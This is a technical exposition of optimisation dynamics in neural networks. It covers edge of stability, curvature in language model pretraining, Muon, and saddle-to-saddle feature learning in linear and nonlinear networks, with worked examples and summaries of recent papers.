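2. Over a pair of steps, the centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. The steep slopes along q point in opposite directions and cancel.
3. What remains is the gradient at the centre plus a contribution from the cubic term of the loss. The average is approximately ∇L(θ̄) + (a²/2)∇λ(θ̄).
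4. Gradient descent moves against this average, so the extra term pushes the centre towards lower sharpness. Doubling the width of the jumps makes the push four times as strong.
5. Once λ falls below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the push fades. Progressive sharpening then raises λ again.

Self-stabilisation depends on the curvature varying across the loss landscape. A purely quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇λ is zero and nothing stops the jumps from growing.

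The effect can be calculated exactly in the two-parameter network. Let D = u² − v² and let r = 1 − uv be the error. One gradient step multiplies D by 1 − η²r². The sharpness at a minimum is √(D² + 4), so each step moves the run towards a flatter part of the valley, by an amount that depends on the square of the error. With very small steps, D would hardly change. Nothing in this network raises the sharpness again along the valley, so the sharpness in the run from (2, 0.6) settled below the limit instead of hovering at it.

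### Central flows and edge flow

Gradient flow is the continuous path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps, and much of the theory of learning uses it because it is easier to analyse. But it has no oscillations and doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it stops describing gradient descent at the edge of stability. In 2025, Cohen and other colleagues proposed a replacement called a central flow, which follows the average position of the run. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, give the equation. If only one direction has reached the limit, and we measure time so that one training step takes time η, it is

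dθ̄/dt = −∇L(θ̄) − (σ²/2)∇λ(θ̄)

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, σ² has to be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. Setting dλ/dt to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇λ · ∇L) / ‖∇λ‖²

The numerator is positive when gradient flow would increase the sharpness. A faster increase would require a larger oscillation to cancel it. If gradient flow would decrease the sharpness, σ² is zero and the run leaves the edge of stability. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

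Because a central flow never lets the sharpness exceed the limit, it can't show how the sharpness of a real run overshoots the limit on first reaching it. Marion's edge flow doesn't impose this constraint. It follows the centre, the direction and the width of the oscillation with three linked equations:

dθ̄/dt = −½[∇L(θ̄ + aq) + ∇L(θ̄ − aq)]

dq/dt = 2[H − (qᵀHq)I]q

da/dt = (λ − 2/η)a

Here H is the Hessian at the centre and I is the identity matrix. The second equation turns q towards the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The third widens the oscillation when the sharpness is above the limit and narrows it when the sharpness is below. The three equations together produce the cycle of self-stabilisation. If a starts at zero, it stays at zero and the system reduces to gradient flow.

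In tests on small networks, edge flow reproduced how the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then settles around it. A vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 showed this overshoot and the accompanying loss spikes. Simulating one training step with edge flow takes as little as two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, while a central flow needs several eigenvectors and the solution of a constrained matrix problem at each step. The derivation neglects some interactions between the three quantities, and Marion doesn't claim that it holds for every loss.

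Regis and Chewi relate these models by separating three time scales. The jumps change direction at every step, their width rises and falls more slowly, and the centre drifts more slowly still. A central flow averages over both the jumps and the changes in their width. Rod flow, an earlier model that treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod, averages only over the jumps. Marion found that the original rod flow missed self-stabilisation at the start of the edge of stability, and Regis and Chewi give a corrected version that captures it. They also derive central flows for Adam and other momentum methods. These models all describe training on the full dataset, so they leave out minibatch noise.

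### Curvature while language models train

Language model training differs greatly from those experiments. It uses minibatches, usually with Adam plus weight decay (AdamW), and a learning rate that changes during the run. A common schedule raises the learning rate from near zero during a warmup, holds it constant, and then lowers it.

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide training into two phases. They mainly trained models of 93 million and 170 million parameters on educational web pages, and repeated some measurements at 270 million and 530 million. In the first phase, the largest Hessian eigenvalues started high and fell steeply. When they cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stopped falling around the end of the warmup, and larger learning rates produced higher spikes.

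Their explanation is that the learning rate had passed the stability limit while the landscape was still sharp. Warmup avoids this by keeping steps small until the sharpness has fallen. If so, a larger peak learning rate should need a longer warmup, and the best warmup length did grow in proportion to the peak rate over most of the range they tested. At the largest rate, 2⁻⁷, the best length stopped growing. Changing the schedule alone produced plateaus in these experiments, so a flat stretch in the loss curve isn't evidence that the run is near a saddle point.

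In the second phase, Zhou and colleagues argue, the strength of the minibatch noise decides where the run settles. This strength, τ, is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. They model training as a random process and derive the long-run probability of being in the basin around a minimum θ*:

P ∝ exp(−F/τ), where F = L(θ*) + (τ/2) log det H(θ*)

The determinant of the Hessian H is the product of its eigenvalues, so log det H is larger when the basin is narrower. Suppose one basin has a loss of 3.00, and a narrower one has a loss of 2.99 and a log determinant larger by 10. A run is equally likely to be in either basin when the noise level τ is 0.002. It is more likely to be in the deeper basin when τ is lower, and in the wider basin when τ is higher.

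The experiments broadly agree with this theory. Larger batches reached lower losses after the same number of steps, in basins that looked narrower. Three changes that each divide η/B by 16 gave nearly the same loss curve: multiplying the batch size by 16, dividing the learning rate by 16, and multiplying the batch size by 4 while dividing the learning rate by 4. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different curve.

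The pictures of wide and narrow basins are weaker evidence. They are slices along a random direction without filter normalisation, so a change in the size of the weights could make a basin look wider. The formula also requires every eigenvalue of H to be positive. In a degenerate landscape, at least one eigenvalue is zero, so log det H is minus infinity and the formula can't be used to compare basins.

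Cai and colleagues tested for the edge of stability more directly, at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. Their models had between 43 million and 787 million parameters and mostly trained on web text with AdamW. With minibatches, comparing the sharpness with 2/η isn't enough, because the curvature changes from one batch to the next. If the curvature h along one direction has mean m and variance s², the squared error grows on average by a factor of

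(1 − ηm)² + η²s²

This is below 1 only if the learning rate η is less than 2m/(m² + s²). If the curvature h is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the limit is 0.1, whereas for a constant curvature of 10 it is 0.2.

They couldn't calculate this limit for a whole network, so they estimated it by simulation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added a penalty to cancel any negative curvature, and ran the optimiser on the result at a range of learning rates. If the smallest rate that made the parameters diverge was close to the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as at the edge of stability.

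Training at the edge was common but not universal. In one set of runs, models spent much of training there at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 sequences, less at 256, and none when the batch was small enough. Lowering the learning rate took runs away from the edge. After a moderate cut, they could return as the curvature rose again, but after a large cut they didn't. Some runs with very high learning rates went far past the limit. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulated limit was on average about a tenth of the rate in use. Training didn't diverge, but it ended at a higher loss.

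These results may overlap with the noise-governed phase. A batch of 512 sequences holds about 0.52 million tokens, and the batches in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison ranged from 0.49 million to 7.8 million. Some of the effects they attribute to noise may therefore come from the stability limit, since changing the learning rate or batch size affects both.

Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature at every stage they examined, including in runs that weren't at the edge of stability. After warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth as large as the largest positive one, measured after Adam's rescaling. They call this state the edge of convexity because the landscape is nearly a bowl but never quite becomes one. Along a direction of negative curvature, a quadratic model predicts that an error will grow at any learning rate. For plain gradient descent with ηλ = 2 in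 the sharpest direction, a ratio of only 0.01 would make the error grow by 2 per cent per step, or more than sevenfold in 100 steps. The actual runs stayed stable, so the quadratic model fails even over fairly short stretches of training. Persistent negative curvature doesn't mean that a run is near a saddle point, because a saddle point also requires a gradient of zero.

### Why early sharpness rises in some runs and falls in others

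Zhou and colleagues present the early fall in sharpness they observed as the opposite of progressive sharpening, but much of the conflict comes from when each study starts measuring and how long it continues. They say in a footnote that sharpness is extremely low at initialisation and jumps after the first update, and their curves begin after that jump. Cohen and colleagues also saw a brief dip at the start. In the two-parameter network, the largest eigenvalue falls from about 1 to 0.5 and then rises to 2 along the path from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1), so whether a study would report flattening or sharpening depends on which part of the path it covers.

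Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of the first 4 trillion tokens and again through a final stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. This is the best evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at a realistic scale. But the learning rate was falling during nearly all of that rise, which raised the stability limit, so the increase partly reflects the schedule. Critical sharpness also depends on the direction of the update. In a small network trained on the full dataset, it stayed almost constant early on and then jumped, while the largest eigenvalue rose steadily.

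The learning rate schedule may also affect the early fall. In smaller transformers, where Kalra and colleagues could measure the preconditioned sharpness itself, it closely followed changes in the learning rate, falling as the rate rose during warmup, staying at the limit while the rate was constant, and rising when the rate came down. On this account, warmup lowers the sharpness by gradually lowering the limit, whereas on Zhou and colleagues' account, the sharpness falls as the model leaves its starting region, and warmup keeps the steps small in the meantime. Both effects could be present, and separating them would require runs with a learning rate too low for the sharpness to reach the limit.

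### What changes under Muon

Muon, an optimiser that developers increasingly use for language models, changes the relation between curvature and step size. It decomposes the gradient of each weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give the size of the gradient along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon then discards Σ and updates the weights in the direction UVᵀ. It therefore moves equally far along each of these directions, however small the gradient is there, whereas plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks.

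Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum in language models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic loss, when ηλ = 2, a step leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses the first. Under Muon, these two effects no longer coincide.

A quadratic example with three directions, each of curvature 1, and a learning rate of 1 shows why. If the singular values of the gradient are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, the run is 1.1 away from the minimum in each direction. A step of 1 in each direction falls just short, so the next update points the same way and the cosine between the two updates is 1. If the singular values are 2.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the same step overshoots in the last two directions, so the next update reverses in those two and the cosine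 is −1/3. Yet the curvature measure that determines whether the loss rises, which is the total curvature divided by the sum of the singular values, is 3/3.3 in both cases.

In the language models, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon still rose to about 2/η and levelled off. Successive updates tended to point slightly against each other, and larger batches brought them closer to exact reversal, though they remained far from it. Zhou and colleagues also saw the same early instability under Muon, with spikes and plateaus in training when the warmup was too short. When Chen and colleagues increased the learning rate at some checkpoints of the 22-million-parameter and 130-million-parameter models, the loss rose at first, but by the end of the schedule the validation loss was lower than it would have been without the increase.

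## Why linear networks learn in plateaus and drops

For linear networks, researchers can use the data to calculate the order in which features are learned. The limit that curvature places on step size doesn't determine which feature a network learns first. A linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinear function between its layers. With two layers, it multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, which is equivalent to multiplying the input by the single matrix W₂W₁. But its loss depends on products of parameters, which is enough to produce plateaus, sudden drops and a definite order of learning.

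The calculation comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied it to how people learn categories.

### The equation for one mode

Suppose the loss is squared error and the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The data then affects training only through a matrix C, which holds the average product of each output coordinate with each input coordinate. Up to a constant, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁ − C.

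The singular value decomposition expresses C as a sum of modes, which are the features in this setting. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are linked in the data.

Suppose also that the initial weights are small and aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer. If W₁ carries a mode with strength u and W₂ carries it with strength v, that mode contributes ½(s − uv)² to the loss. This is the two-parameter network from the first section with a target of s instead of 1. Under gradient flow,

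du/dt = v(s − uv)

dv/dt = u(s − uv)

where t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If u and v start equal, they stay equal. Let x = uv be the learned strength of the mode. By the product rule, dx/dt = (u² + v²)(s − x), and u² + v² = 2x when u = v, so

dx/dt = 2x(s − x)

While x is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate 2s. As it approaches s, the factor s − x slows it down. The result is an S-shaped curve:

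x(t) = s / [1 + (s/x₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

where x₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half its final height at t ≈ (1/2s) ln(s/x₀).

### A network with two modes

If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at x₀ = 10⁻⁶, they reach half their full strength at times of about 2.5 and 6.9. The loss is ½(3 − x₁)² + ½(1 − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the learned strengths.

| Time | x₁ (target 3) | x₂ (target 1) | Loss |
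|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 4.999 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.00005 | 4.549 |
| 3 | 2.869 | 0.0004 | 0.508 |
| 4.5 | 3.000 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 6.9 | 3.000 | 0.496 | 0.127 |
| 9 | 3.000 | 0.985 | 0.000 |

The loss stays near 5, drops to about 0.5, levels off there, and then falls to 0. The second mode grows alongside the first from the beginning. By t = 4.5 it is 8,000 times its starting size, but it is still too small to affect the loss much.

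A single matrix trained on the same data can represent the same functions, but each mode follows dx/dt = s − x, with no factor of x to slow it at the start. From near zero, both modes reach half their final strength at t ≈ 0.69, and the loss falls smoothly. So the data determines which mode is stronger, but strength affects the timing only because the network has two layers. Since the data and the available functions are the same in both networks, this is one of the clearest cases in which the shape of the landscape affects the order of learning.

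### Plateaus as saddle points

Both plateaus are near saddle points. At the first, the network has learned neither mode, and at the second it has learned only the stronger one. The two-parameter network had a negative curvature of −1 at the origin, and with a target of s this becomes −s. The first saddle therefore has negative curvatures of −3 and −1, and training leaves it mainly along the −3 direction. At the second saddle, the only negative curvature left is −1. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

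A smaller starting value x₀ brings the run closer to the saddle and lengthens the plateaus, but only in proportion to ln(1/x₀). Reducing x₀ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² moves the half-way time from 2.5 to 4.8 for the stronger mode and from 6.9 to 13.8 for the weaker one. The stronger mode still takes about 0.7 units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, and the weaker one about 2.2. The drops therefore look steeper on a plot that covers the whole run, although they last as long as before.

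Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, give the rule for any number of modes. If ρ is the initial scale, measured like x₀ as a product of two weights, then at time t the network has learned the modes with

s > ln(1/ρ) / (2t)

and almost nothing of the others. With ρ = 10⁻⁶ and t = 4, the threshold is 1.7, which is between the two strengths in the example. The rule holds exactly only as ρ goes to zero, and only while the hidden layer has room. A network with ten hidden units can learn at most the ten strongest modes.

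For the stronger mode to be learned first, the modes also need comparable starting strengths. If the stronger mode starts at 10⁻⁶ but the weaker one starts above about 0.007, the weaker one reaches half its final strength first. The network still starts near the same saddle, with the same curvatures, so curvature alone doesn't determine the order.

### Broad categories before fine distinctions

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network to list the properties of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One property belongs to all four, one only to the animals, one only to the plants, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Counting each property as 0 or 1, the modes have these strengths:

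- √7 ≈ 2.65 for what all four items have in common
- √3 ≈ 1.73 for the difference between animals and plants
- 1 for the difference between canary and salmon, and 1 for the difference between oak and rose

From x₀ = 10⁻⁶, the half-way times would be 2.8, 4.1 and 6.9, with the last two modes reaching half-way at the same time. The network separates animals from plants before it separates a canary from a salmon, because the broad distinction accounts for more of the data.

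During training, the network makes a mistake that nothing in the data supports. The first mode raises its prediction that a salmon can fly to 0.25, because one item in four can fly. The animal–plant mode raises it to 0.5, because one animal in two can. Only the canary–salmon mode brings it back to 0. The total loss falls throughout, while the error on this prediction rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues proved that a single-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

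They also proved a version of the result for larger hierarchies. In their model, each property starts at the top of a family tree as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along each branch, so closely related items have similar properties. Broader distinctions always have larger singular values. The time to learn a level is roughly proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of groups at that level and Δ is how much more similar two items become when they share a group there. If every group splits into four and Δ stays the same, each level takes about twice as long as the one above.

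The order depends on this kind of data, though. If categories at a middle level tend to have opposite properties, that level can have the largest singular value, and the network then learns it before the broader level. The modes also depend on the whole dataset. When Saxe and colleagues added one property shared by the canary and the rose, such as bright colouring, the finest distinctions grouped the items differently, and the salmon's role in them changed even though its own properties stayed the same.

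### Alignment before the loss falls

The exact solution assumes aligned initial weights, but real networks start from random weights that mix the modes. In a linear network, training removes most of this mixing during the first plateau. While W₂W₁ is close to zero, the error is almost exactly C, so the equations simplify to

dW₁/dt ≈ W₂ᵀC

dW₂/dt ≈ CW₁ᵀ

The part of the weights that lies along a mode of strength s soon grows like e^(st). If the growing parts for the modes with strengths 3 and 1 start out equal, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times the second at t = 1 and about 55 times the second at t = 2. The loss in the table was still 4.999 at t = 1.

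*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) gave the name "silent alignment effect" to an early change in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In two-layer linear networks with one output, whitened data and small initial weights, the kernel aligns with the correct linear function while the loss hardly changes. After that, the kernel only grows in scale.

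Martin and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with many outputs. They start W₂ at zero and W₁ at a small random matrix whose hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors, and let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. As ρ goes to zero, the directions align in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss starts to fall only after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ). By the time the loss drops, the directions have converged and the network only has to learn how strong each one should be.

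How quickly the directions separate depends on the gaps between the modes. For a fixed number of modes, the squared error in the direction of the k strongest modes falls at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. If the singular values are closely spaced there, as they can be in very large networks, the guaranteed rate weakens to 1/t. Even in this simple network, a probe for directions would therefore detect a feature much earlier in training than a test of the network's output.

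### When the steps blur or disappear

When two singular values are close, their drops merge into one. With strengths of 3 and 2.9 and x₀ = 10⁻⁶, the half-way times differ by only 0.08, much less than the 0.7 that each drop takes. Reducing x₀ separates the drops, but so slowly that x₀ would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the gap to equal the length of a drop. In Martin and colleagues' high-dimensional limit, the modes form a continuum, so the steps disappear and the loss falls smoothly as the threshold moves down through the singular values. Their simulation used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any practical starting scale. A network can therefore have a smooth loss curve while still learning its features in strict order.

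Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus. If x₀ is 0.1 for both modes in the original example, the half-way times are 0.6 and 1.1, and the drops overlap. The two layers can also start with unequal weights. Gradient flow keeps D = u² − v² constant, so the equation for a mode becomes

dx/dt = √(D² + 4x²) · (s − x)

When D is 10, the square root hardly changes as x grows, and both modes reach half strength at about t = 0.07 from a start near zero. The network behaves much like a single matrix, with no plateau and almost no order to its learning. Large random weights also mix the modes, a case the exact solution doesn't cover. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with large random initial weights learned the same overall function but had different patterns of similarity between their internal representations of the items. When the initial weights were small, the patterns were nearly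 identical.

Correlated inputs are a more serious problem for the theory, because real data is rarely whitened. In the simplest case, the modes keep their directions but the inputs vary by different amounts. If a mode's input pattern has variance λ, its strength follows dx/dt = 2x(s − λx), so the final strength is s/λ but the early growth rate is still 2s. Suppose two modes need final strengths of 3 and 1 and have input variances of 0.1 and 1. Their values of s are then 0.3 and 1, so the network learns the second one first. The order of learning in this case depends on how much each feature varies in the data as well as on how large a weight the finished network gives it.

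In general, the directions of the input correlations differ from the modes of C, so the modes no longer evolve separately. Martin and colleagues note that the order of learning may then depend on the path training takes. They expect early alignment to still occur, because the input correlations hardly affect the equations while the weights are tiny, but their proof requires whitened inputs. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports silent alignment in nonlinear networks on realistic tasks with unwhitened inputs, which vary more in some directions than in others.

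### What depth changes

With N layers, each carrying a mode with the same strength, the equation becomes

dx/dt = N x^(2 − 2/N) (s − x)

For one layer, this gives dx/dt = s − x, and for two layers it gives the S-shaped curve. With three or more layers, the power of x is greater than 1, so growth from a small value is much slower. If every layer starts at 0.001, the two-layer half-way times are 2.5 and 6.9, as before, and the three-layer times are about 333 and 1,000. The drop for the stronger mode still takes about half a unit of time, so the loss is on a plateau for almost the whole run. With three or more layers, the wait before a drop grows as a power of one over the initial scale, rather than as its logarithm, as it does with two.

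The landscape near the origin explains the difference. With two layers, the loss has negative curvature there, so the weights move away exponentially. With three layers, the loss for one mode is ½(s − uvw)², where w is the strength of the third layer. Its Hessian at the origin is zero, so curvature there is not enough to identify the way out or predict how long the escape will take. The origin is still a saddle point, because the loss falls when uvw is slightly positive and rises when it is slightly negative.

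Depth also makes silent alignment harder to analyse. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) predicts that alignment is more prominent in deeper single-output linear networks with small initial weights. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* finds that in deep networks, making the initial weights smaller increases the time to align in the same way as the time until the loss falls. Alignment still comes first in the experiments, but smaller initial weights no longer guarantee the clean separation between the two periods found in two-layer networks. Martin and colleagues regard a rigorous account of how alignment and growth are ordered in deeper networks as an open problem.

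## What sets the order in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, the data alone determines the features to be learned, and you can calculate them before training starts. A nonlinear network has no such fixed set of features, because what one hidden unit can usefully learn depends on what the other units have already learned. But if the initial weights are small, training still starts near a saddle point at the origin, and you can work out which units leave it first.

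### Alternating gradient flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm for two-layer networks with squared-error loss. The network's output is the sum Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) over its hidden units, with σ(0) = 0. A unit is dormant while its weights are close to zero, and active once they are large enough to affect the output. When the dormant units' weights are exactly zero and the active units have jointly minimised the loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight is zero, and training can stall.

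Near such a point, the error r(x) = y(x) − f(x) depends almost entirely on the active units. A dormant unit with weights θ = (w, a) has a utility, which is the average product of its output and the current error:

U(θ) = E[aσ(w·x) · r(x)]

Gradient flow turns each dormant unit towards higher utility. It also changes the unit's size ‖θ‖ at the rate

d‖θ‖/dt = κ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ/‖θ‖)

where κ counts the small weights that multiply together in the unit's output. It is 2 for a linear unit, which has one weight from each layer, and 3 if σ squares its input. The algorithm is as follows:

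1. Start with every unit dormant.
2. Keep the active units fixed. Let each dormant unit turn towards higher utility, and add up κU for it over time.
3. Activate the first unit whose total reaches its threshold. The threshold is ln(1/‖θ(0)‖) when κ = 2 and 1/‖θ(0)‖ − 1 when κ = 3.
4. Let the active units minimise the loss together. If a unit shrinks back to zero, it becomes dormant again.
5. Recalculate the error and return to step 2, unless no dormant units remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

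Steps 2 and 3 correspond to a plateau, and step 4 to a drop.

The simplest case is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own unit and the output is Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. A third input is 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂ plus a little noise, also with variance 1. The average products of the three inputs with the initial error are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the third unit activates first and the loss falls from 1 to 0.02. The average product of each of the other two inputs with the error is now 0.02, so the second plateau lasts about 20 times as long as the first. When their units activate, the weights on x₁ and x₂ go to 1, and the weight on the third input, which the network learned first, returns to 0.

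Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives the correct sequence of saddle points and jump times for diagonal linear networks as the initial weights go to zero. A general proof is still missing, and the evidence for the other networks they studied is more mixed:

| Network | What it gains at each step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | the coefficient of one input | proved for vanishing initial weights |
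| Fully connected linear | one mode | conjectured, with close agreement in simulations |
| Attention without softmax, on linear regression | one principal component of the inputs, largest variance first | derived with approximations, with close agreement in simulations |
| Squaring units, on modular addition | one Fourier frequency | partly proved, with close agreement in simulations |

Unlike the exact linear solution, the conjecture for fully connected networks also covers correlated inputs. At each step, the network would learn the strongest mode of the correlation between the inputs and the current error, then readjust everything it has learned so far.

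*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) shows that while the weights are small, a function that depends on the data but not on the number of units approximates the training dynamics. The function's highest and lowest points determine what the units learn. The paper uses this result to prove a simplicity bias without assuming that a flat boundary separates the classes, but it doesn't identify the features.

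### Fourier features in modular addition

In modular addition, the network adds two numbers a and b, and the result wraps round to zero at p. Kunin and colleagues encode a number a by taking a template, a fixed list of p values, and shifting it circularly by a places. The network receives the encodings of a and b and has to produce the encoding of a + b. Its hidden units square their input.

Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients give the size of each wave. Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant unit has the highest utility when all its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. The utility has no other local maxima. Its highest possible value is proportional to the cube of that coefficient, so a coefficient half as large gives an eighth of the utility. After a group of at least six units has fitted one frequency as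 well as possible, the utility for the remaining units has the same form but without that frequency. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of coefficient size.

One step isn't fully proved. The algorithm activates one unit at a time, while the analysis assumes that a whole group of units activates together.

In a simulation with p = 20, the template had coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and 0 as each frequency is learned. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and the algorithm closely matched its training. However, the largest coefficient also belonged to the lowest frequency, and the smallest to the highest, so this run can't show whether the network learns the largest coefficient first or the lowest frequency first. The utility formula predicts the largest coefficient first, because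 it depends on the coefficient's size and not on the frequency itself.

Most earlier work on modular addition encodes a number as a single 1 in a list of zeros. All the nonzero frequencies then have coefficients of the same size, and the formula gives no preferred order, which leaves the random initial weights to decide. (The simulation trained on every possible pair, so it has no bearing on delayed generalisation to unseen pairs.)

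### Why few units come before many

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why these steps tend to go from simple functions to complex ones. In the paper, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network, and a head in an attention layer. A linear network needs one unit for each mode. For a ReLU network, the number of units needed corresponds to the number of kinks, where the slope of the function changes.

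If a small network has zero gradient, a larger network can compute the same function and also have zero gradient, for example by keeping its extra units at zero. The larger network's loss landscape therefore contains the best solutions of all the smaller ones, usually as saddle points, because the extra units could lower the loss further.

Redundant units stay redundant under gradient flow. Identical units stay identical, as described in the first section, and a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way. In a ReLU network, two units whose weights are positive multiples of each other keep the same ratio. A wide network whose weights satisfy enough of these constraints behaves like a narrow one, and training can only reach functions that the narrow network could also reach. These results hold for deep networks, with any training set and any twice-differentiable loss.

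A randomly initialised network doesn't satisfy the constraints exactly, so training has to bring it close to them. Zhang and colleagues analyse this process only for two-layer networks, where they find two mechanisms. In networks whose units are linear in their incoming weights, all the units grow fastest along the strongest mode, as in the linear theory. When a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, larger units grow at a faster relative rate, so small differences in initial size become large ones.

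The equation dv/dt = v² shows the effect. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second is only at 0.009 at that point. Under dv/dt = v, which is closer to the linear case, the second unit would be at 0.9 in both cases.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding units to a linear network hardly changes its plateaus. Adding heads to an attention layer without softmax shortens that layer's plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones are closer together. When all the modes have equal strength, a linear network learns them in one drop in the loss, but the attention layer still has several plateaus.

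Initial weights can also change which feature comes first. Suppose two units have already turned towards different features, with utilities 1 and 0.8, and their initial sizes are 0.010 and 0.014. By Kunin and colleagues' formula with κ = 3, they activate at times of about 33 and 29, so the weaker feature comes first. Starting both units ten times smaller doesn't change this order. With κ = 2, the times are 2.3 and 2.7, so the stronger feature comes first, and smaller initial weights increase its lead. In the small-weight limit, the data therefore fixes the order when κ = 2, but chance can still affect it when κ = 3. Modular addition partly avoids this problem because every dormant unit has the same best frequency.

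Not every network moves from saddle to saddle. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights first develops rank-one weights, just as a linear network does. But in a tanh network, rank-one weights don't force the units to act as a single unit, so nothing keeps training moving toward the one-unit saddle. It is also unknown whether Zhang and colleagues have found all the saddles. If they have, then whenever training plateaus at a saddle, the network is computing something a narrower network could compute.

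### When one feature depends on another

With whitened inputs, a linear network learns its second mode at the same speed whether or not the first one exists. In a nonlinear network, an early feature can make a later one much easier to learn. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this dependence with a quantity called the leap.

Take d independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two possible targets:

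y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁x₂x₃

The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The first target is a staircase with a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to the previous term. The second target has only one term, which introduces three inputs at once, so its leap is 3.

In a hidden unit with a smooth nonlinearity and random incoming weights of about 1/√d, the x₁ term of the target gives w₁ a gradient that doesn't shrink as d grows. The x₁x₂x₃ term gives w₁ a gradient proportional to w₂w₃, which is only about 1/d. When the target is the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, w₁ therefore grows first. The x₁x₂ term gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, so once w₁ has grown, this gradient is strong and w₂ grows too. The same then happens for w₃. If the target is only x₁x₂x₃, all three weights have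 to grow from a very weak gradient.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the time SGD needs grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is a million for the staircase and a billion for the lone product when d = 1,000. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with technical restrictions on how SGD runs. In that setting, the network learns the relevant inputs in sequence, with saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

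Both targets contain the same product x₁x₂x₃, so the time at which a network learns a feature depends on the rest of the target as well as on the feature's complexity.

### The first escape in deep networks

For deeper nonlinear networks, most proofs cover only the escape from the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study ReLU networks without biases. As in deep linear networks, the Hessian at the origin can't be used to find the escape direction, so they look for the direction in which the loss falls fastest for weights of a given total size.

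They proved that, in this direction, the weight matrices of later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^(1/4). The ReLUs in these layers also have little effect, because most of their inputs are positive or close to zero. The guarantee is weak at realistic depths. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed factor is 2 at layer 16 and 4 at layer 256, and the theorem covers only layers beyond a depth that depends on the data.

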